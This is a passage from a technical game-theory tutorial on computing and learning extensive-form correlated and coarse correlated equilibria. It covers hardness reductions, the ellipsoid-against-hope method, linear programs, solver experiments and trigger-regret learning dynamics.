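Every row and column has the correct sum, and the picker always chooses a true literal. The other three clauses allow similar weights, with each variable still true half the time, so the program gives a total of 2. But the weights for $x\vee y$ imply that exactly one variable is true, while those for $\neg x\vee y$ imply that both have the same value, so no distribution over joint plans can produce both sets of weights. The program's optimum is still an upper bound on what a mediator can achieve.

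The same reduction shows that the best NFCE, LCE, EFCE and coarse equilibria are all NP-hard to find. A joint plan that gives every player the maximum payoff is stable against every deviation, and the bound of $2(1-1/n)$ does not use the incentive constraints. Approximating the best total is also hard, because it is exactly twice the largest fraction of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, and Håstad proved that for clauses with three literals it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum.

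A mediator that takes reports avoids the difficulty, because the picker can tell it the clause and it can then recommend a truth value that suits that clause. The total is therefore always 2.

### Finding any EFCE with "ellipsoid against hope"

Huang and von Stengel showed in 2008 how to find one EFCE in polynomial time, with any number of players and with chance moves. They adapted a method that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had developed for simultaneous games with many players, where the payoff table is also too large to write down. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, explain both algorithms and fix a flaw common to both.

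In a simultaneous game, let $x_s\ge0$ be a weight on each joint action $s$, and write the obedience constraints as $Ux\ge 0$. Each row of $U$ compares obeying one recommendation with one alternative. Now maximise the sum of the weights without requiring them to add up to 1. Either the maximum is 0 or the sum can grow without limit, in which case rescaling any nonzero solution gives a correlated equilibrium. Linear programming duality tells us that the sum is unbounded exactly when the following system has no solution:

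$$
U^{\top}y\le -1,\qquad y\ge 0 .
$$

A solution $y$ would assign weights to the deviations so that their total weighted gain is at least 1 at every joint action the mediator could recommend. The system has a manageable number of unknowns, one per deviation, but too many inequalities, one per joint action.

No such bundle exists, because for any $y$ the players can randomise independently so that the bundle gains nothing on average. In the game of chicken, suppose the bundle puts weight 1 on "stop when told to go" and weight 2 on "go when told to stop". A driver who goes with probability 2/3 gives both deviations the same weighted frequency, since $\tfrac23\cdot1=\tfrac13\cdot2$. Switching from going to stopping and switching back change the driver's payoff by opposite amounts, so the two cancel. The distribution $p$ in Blum and Mansour's algorithm has to satisfy the same balance.

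The ellipsoid method maintains an ellipsoid that must contain a solution if one exists. It tests the centre, and if the centre violates an inequality, it discards the half on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Once the volume falls below a computed limit, it reports that there is no solution. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run it on the system above, which they know to be unsolvable, hence the name. At each centre $y$, the balancing distribution supplies an inequality that $y$ violates. The search fails after polynomially many steps, and the distributions collected by then together rule out every $y$. By duality, some mixture of these distributions satisfies all the obedience constraints, and a small linear program with one variable per distribution finds it.

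Huang and von Stengel carry this over to trees as follows.

1. They write the EFCE conditions as $Az+Bv\ge0$, where $z$ is the distribution over joint plans and $v$ holds auxiliary values for the best disobedience, like those in the two-player program. The vector $z$ is exponentially long, but there are only polynomially many inequalities. Chance moves do no harm, because $z$ is a distribution over joint plans from the outset.
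2. The dual system becomes $A^{\top}y\le-1$, $B^{\top}y=0$, $y\ge0$. The equation $B^{\top}y=0$ makes the weights after each trigger flow down the tree as in a sequence-form strategy, so $y$ is a weighted bundle of trigger deviations.
3. For any such $y$, they compute a balancing strategy for each player, which consists of separate probabilities for the moves at each information set. The number of probabilities is polynomial, even though the strategy spreads over exponentially many plans.
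4. The violated inequality is $(zA^{\top})y\le-1$. The product $zA^{\top}$ looks like a sum over all joint plans, but its entries reduce to expected payoffs that a computer can work out on the tree.
5. When the ellipsoid search fails, a small linear program finds the right mixture of the balancing strategies, and rescaling it gives an EFCE.

In 2010 Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a numerical flaw in the original method. Each balancing distribution combines the original inequalities into a new one, which may need more digits to write down than any of them. The limit at which the search stops depends on the number of digits, so the collected inequalities might still have a solution when it stops. They gave a symmetric game with three players and two actions each on which the algorithm fails to find an exact equilibrium. The algorithm only mixes symmetric independent strategies there, and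 the only equilibrium of that form has irrational probabilities. A slightly modified version still finds approximate equilibria in time that grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired both algorithms by replacing each balancing strategy with a single joint plan. The bundle's expected gain under the balancing strategy is zero, so at least one joint plan gives it no positive gain. Their algorithm finds such a plan by fixing a move at one information set at a time, keeping the expected gain at or below zero. This plan corresponds to one of the original inequalities, so the difficulty with digits disappears, and the output is an exact EFCE that mixes only polynomially many joint plans. The guarantee is theoretical. For simultaneous games, their bound on the number of ellipsoid steps, which they did not try to make tight, is of order $N^6\log u$, where $N$ is the sum of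 the squares of the players' numbers of actions and $u$ is the largest payoff.

*Ellipsoid Against Hope*, a chapter of a 2026 tutorial on Φ-equilibria, compares this approach with learning. Learning algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt T$ need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is too many if $\varepsilon$ must be exponentially small, but they let each player act alone, whereas ellipsoid against hope is a centralised computation. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) notes that Huang and von Stengel's argument relies heavily on the structure of trigger deviations, and extends the method to compute an exact LCE.

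The method does not find the best equilibrium. When the objective is total payoff, a dual solution must satisfy one inequality for each joint plan, and that inequality includes the plan's total payoff as well as the bundle's gain. Finding a violated inequality then means finding the joint plan with the highest combined value. If the bundle is empty, this is the joint plan with the highest total payoff, and finding it in the game of the picker and the setter means satisfying as many clauses as possible. Balancing the bundle is easy, but it gives no control over the total payoff. As a heuristic, Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest preferring joint plans with high totals when the algorithm has a choice.

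### Games where the best equilibrium is still easy

The picker and the setter's problem is hard because only the picker sees the clause. If both saw it, the setter could choose a different value of $x$ for each clause, and they would win every time. More generally, Farina and Sandholm proved in 2020 that the best EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE can all be computed in polynomial time in any two-player game where both players observe every chance move.

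Their proof covers a larger class, the triangle-free games. A triangle consists of two information sets of player 1 that she reaches after the same moves of her own, and two of player 2 that he reaches after the same moves of his own. There are four ways to pair one of her sets with one of his, and in at least three of these pairs, both sets must lie on a common path. For example, the clauses $x\vee y$ and $\neg x\vee y$ form a triangle with the variables $x$ and $y$. In a game without triangles, the consistency constraints again describe genuine distributions, so the compact linear program is exact.

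Games without chance moves are triangle-free. If player 1 makes the same moves on the way to two information sets, only an earlier move by player 2 can determine which one she reaches, and the same holds with the players swapped. A triangle would therefore require each player to move before the other, which is impossible.

Other games may still be manageable if their information structure is simple. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, represent the mediator's possible strategies by a directed acyclic graph called the correlation DAG. The running time for all three notions is exponential only in a parameter of the game's information structure, so it is polynomial in the size of the tree when that parameter is fixed. They also prove that the graph for NFCCE has a better size bound than is possible for EFCCE and EFCE under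 standard complexity assumptions. When the parameter is large, they instead use column generation, which starts with a few joint plans and repeatedly adds ones that improve the solution.

### How hard the best equilibrium is in general

NP-hardness is a lower bound. Cheval and colleagues proved the matching upper bound, membership in NP, for EFCE and several related notions. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and they showed that a short list of joint plans always suffices as the proof.

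Two kinds of probabilities determine all the payoffs and incentives in an EFCE. The first is the probability, for each leaf, that the joint plan leads there. The second is the probability, for each leaf, each information set $I$ on the way to it and each move $a$ at $I$, that the player hears $a$ at $I$ while everyone else's plans lead to the leaf. There are only polynomially many of these numbers, so each joint plan is a point in a space with polynomially many dimensions, and the mediator's distribution is a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in $d$ dimensions is also an average of at most $d+1$ of them, so every EFCE has an equivalent one that mixes only polynomially many joint plans. Given the right plans, a small linear program finds their probabilities and checks the total payoff.

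The best equilibrium then has the following complexity, with the best Nash equilibrium for comparison:

| Notion | Two players, no chance moves | Any number of players, chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE, EFCCE, EFCE | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Agent-form correlated equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| NFCE | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

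The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

The entry for the agent form without chance moves settles a question that von Stengel and Forges had left open. In the reduction, a spoiler either ends the game, which gives him −1 and his opponent 2, or picks a clause and then a literal from it. The opponent sees only the variable and chooses its value. A true literal gives the same payoffs as ending the game, and a false one gives both players 0. To reach a total payoff of 1, the mediator needs the spoiler to accept −1. If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator recommends ending the game and also recommends a true literal at every clause. An agent-form deviator must follow these later recommendations after picking a clause, so he gains nothing. If no assignment satisfies the formula, there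 is always a clause that can give him 0, so he has a reason to deviate. Allowing only one disobedience thus makes the notion harder to optimise, because recommendations at positions that obedient play never reaches affect whether a player deviates.

### Why the best NFCE is harder still

Players in an NFCE learn their whole plans in advance, so the few probabilities that suffice for an EFCE don't capture all the incentives. Cheval and colleagues used this to prove that finding the best NFCE is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

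They begin with the question of whether a formula is true under every assignment. Chance picks one of several small tests at random. An assignment player always chooses the value of a single variable, without knowing which test it is. The other player in the test then moves:

- In a compatibility test, a formula player names one term of the formula (a group of literals joined by "and"), which must not contradict the chosen value.
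- In a knowledge test, the player responsible for variable $x_i$ must repeat the value of some earlier variable $x_j$.
- In a doubt test, the player responsible for $x_i$ either passes and earns 0 or bets on the value of $x_i$, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

The objective is 1 if a player passes the doubt test or succeeds in one of the others, and 0 otherwise. An NFCE that always scores 1 must recommend only satisfying assignments and must keep every player from betting. But the player responsible for $x_i$ has heard all the answers for the knowledge tests in advance, and so knows the earlier variables. Given $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$, $x_i$ must therefore take each of its two values with probability $1/2$. Only the uniform distribution over assignments has this property, so all $2^n$ assignments must satisfy the formula.

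The formula $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge\neg x_2)$ is true only when the variables agree. A mediator could toss a coin between "both true" and "both false". In an NFCE, the player responsible for $x_2$ learns $x_1$ from the recommended answer, infers $x_2$ and wins the bet every time, so the coin toss is not an equilibrium. In an EFCE, that player hears only "pass" on reaching the doubt test. Both values of $x_2$ still look equally likely to the player, so the same coin toss is an equilibrium with a score of 1.

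Cheval and colleagues prove PSPACE-hardness using formulas with both universally and existentially quantified variables, dropping the doubt test for the existential ones. Their construction also shows that the best NFCE may need exponentially many joint plans, so a short list of plans does not always suffice, as it does for EFCE. The construction requires chance moves and a number of players that grows with the formula. They withdrew an earlier claim that the result extends to games without chance moves.

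The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium when the game is given as a payoff table, but on a game tree the best NFCE is at least as hard to find as the best Nash equilibrium, and strictly harder unless ∃ℝ equals PSPACE.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Horn (2026) raised the lower bound for computing the best NFCE to EXPTIME-hardness. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, since one can also solve it in exponential time by writing out the full payoff table and solving the ordinary linear program. Because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does computing the best NFCE, whereas the hardness of computing the best EFCE depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. For finding any one NFCE, the same paper gives a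 new upper bound of PPAD.

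## Coarse correlation: choosing whether to obey before seeing the move

The two-player program for the best EFCE has a separate block of constraints for every move the mediator might recommend, and solving it on large games can run out of memory. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, defined extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), a weaker notion with a smaller program. The mediator still recommends one move at a time, but a player must decide whether to obey each recommendation before seeing it.

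### What the player knows and what refusing costs

A player who reaches an information set knows where she is, which moves she has made so far, and the distribution from which the mediator drew the joint plan. She does not yet know which move the mediator recommends there. If she agrees to obey, she hears the move and must play it, then decides again at the next information set she reaches. If she refuses, she can play any move, but she gets no recommendations for the rest of the game.

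The four main notions differ in what the mediator reveals at a time and in when the player decides:

| | Decides before hearing | Decides after hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at the start | NFCCE | NFCE |
| One move at a time | EFCCE | EFCE |

A deviation in an EFCCE therefore consists of an information set $I$ and a plan $y$ for $I$ and everything below it. The player accepts every recommendation until she reaches $I$, then refuses and follows $y$. In the notation of the EFCE definition, and with $x_i\to I$ meaning that player $i$'s plan makes all of $i$'s moves on the way to $I$, the distribution $\mu$ is an EFCCE if, for every $i$, $I$ and $y$,

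$$
\sum_{z\in Z_I} c(z)\,u_i(z)\,\Pr_\mu\big[x_i\to z,\;x_{-i}\to z\big]
\;\ge\;
\sum_{z\in Z_I} c(z)\,u_i(z)\,\Pr_\mu\big[x_i\to I,\;x_{-i}\to z\big]\,y[z].
$$

The player with 20 cards can start a deviation in 40 ways in an EFCE, 20 ways in an EFCCE and one way in an NFCCE.

Every EFCE is an EFCCE, because for any fixed $I$ and $y$, adding up the EFCE inequalities for all moves $a$ at $I$ gives the EFCCE inequality. On the left, the leaves below these moves together make up $Z_I$. On the right, the probabilities of hearing each move add up to the probability of reaching $I$.

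Every EFCCE is in turn an NFCCE. This follows from adding up the EFCCE inequalities for the information sets at which player $i$ makes her first move. Her plan never rules out reaching these sets, since she has not moved before them. Each leaf lies below at most one of them, and leaves where she never moves pay her the same whether she obeys or not. The sum is therefore the NFCCE inequality, which compares full obedience with one fixed plan for the whole game.

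### Coarse trigger deviations

*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics* defines EFCCE through maps on sequence-form strategies.

 The paper, whose full title is *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022), calls them coarse trigger deviations. Refusing at $I$ and then following $y$ changes the vector $x$ as follows, where $\sigma_I$ is the player's sequence on the way to $I$:

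$$
\phi(x)[Jb]=
\begin{cases}
x[\sigma_I]\;y[Jb] & \text{if } J \text{ is } I \text{ or lies below it},\\
x[Jb] & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Each new entry is a fixed multiple of one old entry, so the map is linear. If every player has low regret for these maps, the empirical distribution of play is an approximate EFCCE.

In the small tree from the first section, the player reached D with probability 0.4, and actions 7, 8 and 9 had entries 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Refusing at D and playing 7 changes these to 0.4, 0 and 0. The EFCE deviation "play 7 when told 8" changes them to 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and no coarse trigger deviation does the same.

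### A game with one move each

When each player has a single information set, an EFCCE is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. For example, suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 1/2 to each player. The mediator picks a move uniformly at random and recommends it to both players. A player who obeys always earns 1/2. A player who refuses before seeing the recommendation and plays rock wins, loses and ties equally often, which earns $(1-1+\tfrac12)/3=1/6$, and the other two moves earn the same. The distribution is therefore an EFCCE, but it is not an EFCE, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock and can earn 1 with paper.

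The players earn a total of 1 here, but only 1/3 in any correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator gives each of the three ties probability $t$ and each of the six other outcomes probability $w$. A player told "rock" has an expected payoff, multiplied by the probability of being told "rock", of $t/2$ for obeying, $t-w/2$ for playing paper and $3w/2-t$ for playing scissors. Obeying is best only if $w\ge t$ and $t\ge w$, so all nine outcomes have probability 1/9 and the total payoff is 1/3. Every other correlated equilibrium has the same total, because averaging it over all relabellings of the moves and players gives a distribution of this symmetric form without changing the total.

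### Why the student and professor cannot show the difference

At an information set with two actions and no later move by the same player, the EFCCE condition is as strict as the EFCE condition. Always playing X changes the player's action only when the recommendation is Y, so it is the same deviation as "play X when told Y". In the signalling game, every information set has two actions and nobody moves twice, so the EFCCEs are exactly the EFCEs.

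The game does separate EFCCE from NFCCE. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to choose which signal the professor accepts, then recommends that signal to a good student always and to a bad student with probability 1/6. A good student earns 4 by obeying and 2 on average by picking a signal herself. A bad student earns 1 by obeying and 3 by picking. In an EFCCE the student decides whether to obey after learning her type, so a bad student would refuse. In an NFCCE she decides before learning it, when obeying and picking both earn 2.5 on average, so she has no reason to opt out. The professor earns 7.5, compared with 6 from rejecting everyone.

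A second move can separate EFCCE from EFCE even when every choice has only two options. Zhang and colleagues give a game in which chance picks left or right and only player 1 sees which. She signals left or right, and player 2, who sees only the signal, guesses what chance picked. Player 1 earns a point if the guess is correct. If chance picked left and she signalled left, she can earn another point by naming player 2's guess. Player 2 always earns 0.

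Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to choose between two joint plans. In one, player 1 signals truthfully, player 2 believes her, and she names "left" for the extra point. In the other, both always play right. When chance picks left, she earns 2 under the truthful plan and 0 under the other, or 1 on average. If she decides to disobey before hearing the recommended signal, she also earns at most 1, so this distribution is an EFCCE. But if she hears the recommendation "right", she knows that player 2 will guess right. She can signal left, name "right" and earn 1 instead of 0, so the distribution is not an EFCE.

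Coarse equilibria also differ from the agent form, in which a player may disobey at only one information set. Cheval and colleagues correct an earlier claim that every NFCCE is an agent-form correlated equilibrium. In their counterexample, two players move simultaneously, and either can end the game for 2 each. Otherwise they choose between $s$ and $\ell$. Matching choices pay nothing, and different choices pay 5 to the player of $s$ and 1 to the player of $\ell$. If the mediator tosses a coin to decide who plays $s$, obeying earns 3 on average and the best fixed move earns 2.5, so this is an NFCCE. But a player told to play $\ell$ expects 1 and would rather end the game for 2. The converse is also false. The agent-form equilibrium in which a lone player stops because of bad advice about the next move is not an NFCCE, since opting out at the start earns 1.

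### The saddle point and the linear program

For two players and no chance moves, the weights $\xi[\sigma,\tau]$ from the EFCE program again describe everything the mediator can do. Let $\Xi$ be the set of valid weights, and let $\xi_i(\sigma_I;z)$ be the weight for leaf $z$ with player $i$'s own sequence replaced by $\sigma_I$. Farina and colleagues write the search for an EFCCE as a contest between the mediator, who picks $\xi$, and a deviator, who picks a player, an information set and a plan:

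$$
\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\max_{i,\,I,\,y}\;\sum_{z\in Z_I}u_i(z)\Big(\xi_i(\sigma_I;z)\,y[z]-\xi[\sigma_1(z),\sigma_2(z)]\Big).
$$

The bracketed expression is the deviator's gain. An EFCCE always exists, so the value is at most 0, and any $\xi$ that attains the minimum is an EFCCE. To get an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least some threshold, one restricts $\Xi$ to weights whose total payoff meets the threshold.

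Linear programming duality replaces the inner maximum with a set of constraints. For player 1, they amount to

$$
\sum_{z\in Z_I}u_1(z)\,\xi[\sigma_1(z),\sigma_2(z)]\;\ge\;v_I(I),
$$

$$
v_I(J)\;\ge\;\sum_{z:\,\sigma_1(z)=Jb}u_1(z)\,\xi[\sigma_I,\sigma_2(z)]\;+\sum_{K\text{ next after }Jb}v_I(K)\quad\text{for every move } b \text{ at } J .
$$

These are the EFCE constraints with $\xi[\sigma_I,\cdot]$ in place of $\xi[Ia,\cdot]$, so the program needs one block for each information set instead of one for each recommended move. The NFCCE program has a single block per player, with $\xi[\varnothing,\cdot]$. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the coarse constraint holds because $1/2 \ge 1/6$, but the EFCE constraint for "rock" fails because $1/6 < 1/3$.

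Finding the best EFCCE is NP-hard in games with chance moves, by a reduction from SAT. Farina and colleagues add that the reduction also works for three players without chance moves, because a third player who gains when the other two fail can take the place of chance in picking the clause.

Zhang and colleagues bound the size of the program for each notion in general games. Let $b$ be the largest number of moves at a node, $d$ the depth of the tree, and $k$ the largest number of information sets that could be the players' latest ones, given what is public. Up to factors polynomial in the size of the tree, the bounds are $(b+1)^k$ for NFCCE, $(b+d-1)^k$ for EFCCE and $(bd)^k$ for EFCE. The last two depend on the depth because their programs have to track where a player refused, and for EFCE also which move she refused. With $b=3$, $d=10$ and $k=4$, the three expressions are 256, 20,736 and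 810,000.

### Experiments on three games

Farina and colleagues solved all three programs on two-player games without chance moves, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a 64-core machine with 512 GB of memory. Two of the games come from *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*. In Sheriff, a smuggler loads illegal items and bargains over a bribe with a sheriff who may inspect the cargo. In Battleship, two fleets take turns shooting at each other. In the third game, Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands for prize cards, and a tied bid discards the prize.

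The table shows some of their results, with times and best total payoffs in the order NFCCE, EFCCE, EFCE. Relevant pairs are the pairs of sequences that need a weight in the program.

| Game | Relevant pairs / all pairs | Running times | Best totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff: 10 items, bribe up to 2, 2 rounds | 3,717 / 10,450 | 0.11 s, 0.25 s, 0.31 s | 13.64, 9.57, 9.08 |
| Sheriff: 20 items, bribe up to 5, 4 rounds | 13 million / 5.4 billion | 13 min, 1 h 34 min, 6 h 26 min | 28.57, 25, 25 |
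| Sheriff: 20 items, bribe up to 7, 4 rounds | 53 million / 51 billion | 6 h 32 min, 11 h 59 min, out of memory | 38.10, 35, none |
| Battleship: 2×2 grid, 2 rounds | 35,240 / 679,500 | 0.36 s, 0.51 s, 0.69 s | 0, −2.10, −2.10 |
| Battleship: 3×2 grid, 4 rounds | 26 million / 44 billion | 26 min, 1 h 3 min, 2 h 57 min | 0, −1.96, −1.96 |
| Goofspiel: 6 cards | 7 million / 680 billion | 14 min, 42 min, 1 h 11 min | 21, 21, 21 |

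On small games, the EFCCE program had a small speed advantage over the EFCE program. On the four games where EFCCE took more than a minute and EFCE also finished, EFCCE was 1.7 to 4.1 times as fast. The NFCCE program was usually even faster, though on one Battleship game it took 6.7 seconds and EFCCE took 2.7.

The gap between the new program and earlier methods is wider for NFCCE. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, in *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games*, had proposed two algorithms that add joint plans a few at a time. On the smallest Battleship game, the first took 30 minutes and the second 25 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for the new program. On the next larger game, the first did not finish within 24 hours and the second took 3 hours 17 minutes, compared with 6.7 seconds. Neither finished within 24 hours on the two largest games. Farina and colleagues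 attribute part of the difference to the number of variables, which grows with the number of all sequence pairs in the older algorithms but only with the number of relevant pairs in theirs.

They also computed the full set of average payoffs that each notion allows in three small games. In a Sheriff game, EFCCE allows more payoffs than EFCE, and NFCCE allows more than EFCCE. In three-card Goofspiel, EFCCE and NFCCE allow the same payoffs and EFCE allows fewer, but the highest total payoff is the same for all three. In Battleship on a 2×1 board, EFCE and EFCCE allow the same payoffs and NFCCE allows more.

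### Speed, payoff and commitment

The extra payoff came almost entirely from NFCCE. Of the 13 games on which both programs finished, the best EFCCE beat the best EFCE only in the smallest Sheriff game, by about 5 per cent. In Goofspiel even NFCCE added nothing, because the prize cards sum to 21 and a mediator can secure that total under any of the notions by preventing ties.

Both coarse notions require a way to hold a player to a move she would rather not make. In the tie example, a player who has just heard "rock" must play it even though she knows paper would win. Software that moves for her could enforce this, but if she makes the move herself, the total falls back to 1/3. An EFCCE requires less commitment than an NFCCE, since each acceptance covers one move rather than the whole game. Still, the best EFCCE that the program finds may rely on such commitment even when some EFCE has the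 same total.

Having to choose whether to obey before seeing the move does not matter if the equilibrium is only a step in another calculation. Some algorithms for Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy before the other responds, solve an EFCE program as a relaxation of the original problem. Farina and colleagues suggest using EFCCE instead because it takes less computation. Learning an EFCCE also takes less computation, since the method in *Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) avoids the balancing computation that learning an EFCE requires in every round.

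## Learning extensive-form correlated equilibria through trigger regret

The linear programs and the ellipsoid method need one computer that knows every player's payoffs. Players can also reach an EFCE by repeating the game and adjusting their own strategies. Such learning is called uncoupled when a player's updates depend on its own payoffs and on how the others have played, but not on the others' payoffs. Regret matching is uncoupled in simultaneous-move games.

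The link between regret and equilibrium from the first section also holds on a tree. If every player has low average regret for trigger deviations (trigger regret), the record of play is an approximate EFCE. Each player therefore needs an algorithm that keeps trigger regret low without listing every plan.

### Learning over deviations and playing a fixed point

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, turn any algorithm for external regret into one for Φ-regret. Their algorithm learns which deviation to make instead of which strategy to play. Let $X$ be a convex set of strategies and $\Phi$ a convex set of linear maps from $X$ to itself. In each round $t$:

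1. An external-regret algorithm that has $\Phi$ as its set of choices outputs a deviation $\phi^{(t)}$.
2. The player finds a fixed point of that deviation, a strategy $x^{(t)}$ with $\phi^{(t)}(x^{(t)})=x^{(t)}$, and plays it.
3. The player observes the payoff vector $u^{(t)}$ and tells the algorithm that each deviation $\phi$ would have earned $\langle u^{(t)},\phi(x^{(t)})\rangle$.

A fixed point always exists, because $\phi^{(t)}$ is a continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. The payoff in step 3 is linear in $\phi$, so standard algorithms apply. The external regret of the algorithm in step 1 is

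$$
\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big\langle u^{(t)},\phi(x^{(t)})\big\rangle-\big\langle u^{(t)},\phi^{(t)}(x^{(t)})\big\rangle\Big)
=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\langle u^{(t)},\phi(x^{(t)})-x^{(t)}\big\rangle .
$$

The two sides are equal because $\phi^{(t)}(x^{(t)})=x^{(t)}$, and the right side is the player's Φ-regret. Any bound on the external regret is therefore a bound on the Φ-regret.

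Blum and Mansour's method has the same structure. For a player with $N$ actions, a linear deviation is a matrix that assigns each action a replacement distribution, and their learner plays a distribution that is a fixed point of that matrix.

An approximate fixed point is enough. If the deviation moves the strategy in round $t$ by at most $1/\sqrt t$, the errors over $T$ rounds add at most a constant times $\sum_t 1/\sqrt t\le 2\sqrt T$ to the regret, and standard external-regret algorithms already have regret of that order.

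Gordon and colleagues credit Hazan and Kale (2007) with essentially the same idea. Hazan and Kale's running time grows with the number of corners of $\Phi$. For example, when the strategies form a cube in $d$ dimensions, the linear deviations have $(2d)^d$ corners, or about ten trillion for $d=10$. Working directly with matrices requires only $d^2=100$ entries.

A player needs an external-regret algorithm for trigger deviations and a fast way to find the fixed points of those deviations to use the reduction on a game tree.

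### Trigger deviations as matrices

Take the deviation that waits for move $a$ at information set $I$ and then follows $y$, a strategy for $I$ and everything below it. On sequence-form vectors it is the map

$$
\phi_{Ia\to y}(x)=x^{-Ia}+x[Ia]\;y .
$$

Here $x^{-Ia}$ is $x$ with the entries for $Ia$ and every sequence below it set to zero, and $y$ is padded with zeros outside the part of the tree it covers. The map takes the probability that $x$ puts on $Ia$ and redistributes it according to $y$. In matrix form, the column for $Ia$ is $y$, the columns for sequences below $Ia$ are zero, and every other column has a single 1 on the diagonal.

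The small tree from the first section shows the effect. Suppose a player who is told 1 at A plays 2 instead and then 7 at D. With the strategy used there as an example, the deviation gives:

| | A1 | A2 | B3 | B4 | C5 | C6 | D7 | D8 | D9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The 0.6 from A1 moves to A2 and D7, and the player who was told 2 still plays 7, 8 and 9 as before.

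Gordon and colleagues place trigger regret strictly between external regret and linear swap regret. In *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) let the student and the professor in the signalling game cycle through the four joint plans of the EFCE with delayed recommendations. The student's trigger regret is zero after every full cycle, but her linear swap regret grows by 1.5 per round because she could have copied the good student's signal.

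### One learner per trigger, and one to mix them

Farina and colleagues build the external-regret algorithm from small parts in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*. For each trigger $Ia$, a local learner outputs a strategy $y_{Ia}$ for play from $I$ onwards. They use counterfactual regret minimisation for this, though any external-regret algorithm for sequence-form strategies would do. A separate learner, the mixer, uses regret matching to give each trigger a weight $\lambda_{Ia}$, with the weights adding up to 1. The deviation for the round is

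$$
\phi=\sum_{Ia}\lambda_{Ia}\,\phi_{Ia\to y_{Ia}} .
$$

After the round, the local learner for $Ia$ receives the part of the payoff vector at and below $I$, multiplied by $x[Ia]$. A trigger that the player rarely activates therefore has little influence, like a rarely played action in Blum and Mansour's method. The mixer receives the payoff that each trigger would have earned with its current $y_{Ia}$.

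The regret of the combination is at most the mixer's regret plus the largest regret of any local learner. Let $Ia$ be the trigger of the best trigger deviation in hindsight. The mixer's regret bounds how much the combination loses compared with always using trigger $Ia$ and the strategies its local learner chose. The local learner's regret bounds how much those strategies lose compared with the best fixed $y$. The regrets of the other local learners do not add to this bound.

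### A fixed point built down the tree

The deviation $\phi$ is a matrix with a row and a column for each sequence, so a general linear solver could find a fixed point. Farina and colleagues instead use the tree to build one. They start with the empty sequence, which always has probability 1, and fill in one information set at a time from the top.

Suppose they have reached $I$ and know every entry above it, including $x[\sigma_I]$, the probability with which the player makes the moves leading to $I$. Triggers higher up can also send probability to the moves at $I$. The amount they send to move $a$ is

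$$
r[a]=\sum_{Kc:\,K\text{ above }I}\lambda_{Kc}\;y_{Kc}[Ia]\;x[Kc],
$$

which is already known. If $x[\sigma_I]=0$, all entries at $I$ are zero. Otherwise the moves at $I$ become the states of a small Markov chain. From move $b$, the chain:

- jumps to a move drawn from $y_{Ib}$, with probability $\lambda_{Ib}$;
- jumps to a move drawn in proportion to $r$, with probability equal to the total weight of the triggers on the path to $I$;
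- stays at $b$ otherwise.

The stationary distribution of this chain, multiplied by $x[\sigma_I]$, gives the entries at $I$. The chain has only as many states as there are moves at $I$.

A worked example from the same paper, extended here to the small tree, mixes three triggers:

| Trigger | Weight | What the player does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Told 1 at A | 1/2 | Plays 2, then 7 at D |
| Told 2 at A | 1/3 | Plays 1, then 3 at B or 5 at C |
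| Told 3 at B | 1/6 | Plays 4 |

At A, the chain moves from 1 to 2 with probability 1/2 and from 2 to 1 with probability 1/3. Its stationary distribution puts 2/5 on 1 and 3/5 on 2.

At B, the trigger "told 1 at A" lies on the path and has weight 1/2. The only probability coming in from above is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac15$, all of it for action 3. The chain therefore moves from 3 to 4 with probability 1/6 and otherwise stays at 3, and it moves from 4 to 3 with probability 1/2. Its stationary distribution puts 3/4 on action 3 and 1/4 on action 4, so the entries at B are $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac25=0.3$ and $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac25=0.1$. All the probability at C goes to 5, and all the probability at D goes to 7.

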